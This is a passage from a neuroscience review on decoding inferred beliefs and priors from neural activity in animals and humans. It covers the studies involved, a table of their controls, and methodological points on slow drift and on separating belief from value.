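The closest approach to decoding a belief inferred from behavior is *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), which studied what mice expect before they see a stimulus. These expectations, or subjective priors, biased the mice's decisions almost optimally, but they depended on the mice's own past actions and not on the stimuli they had seen. A researcher looking only for the ideal prior would therefore have been looking for the wrong variable. The subjective prior appeared at every level of processing, from early visual areas to motor areas.

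Some of this activity could be preparation for a movement. The study argues that what the activity is called matters less than its properties, such as predicting choices on trials where the stimulus has zero contrast and the mouse has only its expectations to go on. That is reasonable for describing the signal, but the distinction matters for inferring beliefs, because a habit of repeating past actions would also depend on past actions and predict choices when there is nothing to see. Researchers could tell movement preparation from expectation by reversing which movement reports which stimulus. Activity that prepares the movement should then reverse, while activity that carries an expectation about the stimulus should stay the same.

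Parés-Pujolràs, Kelly and Murphy recently studied people who accumulated evidence in a changing environment. In *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates*, they report that different brain signals reflect the current belief and the momentary changes to it. A researcher studying recoding could therefore compare both the level of an inferred belief and the size of each update with neural activity.

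*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026) followed neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats while they learned how foraging sites run out and refill. As the rats learned the rule, the activity came to reflect inferred future states before each outcome and rule-based changes in value after it. This is a potential problem for IRC models that assume a fixed internal model, because if the brain's update rule changes during training, a single rule fitted to all the sessions will match none of them well.

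### Which controls the studies used

The table lists the variable that each study related to brain activity or behavior, and the controls most relevant to belief.

| Study | Variable | From a fitted internal model? | Relevant controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2023 | True distance and direction to the target | No | Left-out trials; random decoders; changes to texture, joystick and position |
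| Noel and colleagues, 2022 | True distances and angles | No | Movement and gaze in the same model; passive viewing for area 7a |
| Noel and colleagues, 2024 | True distance to the target | No | Decoding across texture densities; removal of dependencies between neurons |
| Shahidi and colleagues, 2024 | Waiting time and reward ratio | No | Left-out data; comparison with the true variables and the full activity |
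| *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* | None decoded; two strategies compared | No | Inactivation of two areas |
| *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* | Subjective prior based on past actions | Inferred from behavior, but not with IRC | Trials with a zero-contrast stimulus |

Researchers also need to control for slow drift. Beliefs and neural activity both tend to change gradually, so they can correlate by chance over a long recording. If each keeps 95% of its value from one time step to the next, 1,000 steps provide only about as much evidence as 51 independent measurements. A correlation of 0.2 would be very strong evidence if all 1,000 steps were independent, but here it could easily arise by chance. Researchers can check for this by pairing the neural activity with the inferred beliefs from a different session, which should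 remove any real relationship but keep the drift.

To separate belief from value, researchers can change the reward without changing the probability of getting it. If the food doubles in size, activity that represents its expected value should change, while activity that represents the chance of finding it should not. The three changes that Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues made to the steering task left the juice reward the same, so they do not test this. A larger reward may also make an animal more alert and alter its neural activity in other ways. Researchers could check for this by showing the animal whether the box holds food, so that they know its belief, and then measuring how reward size affects the activity.
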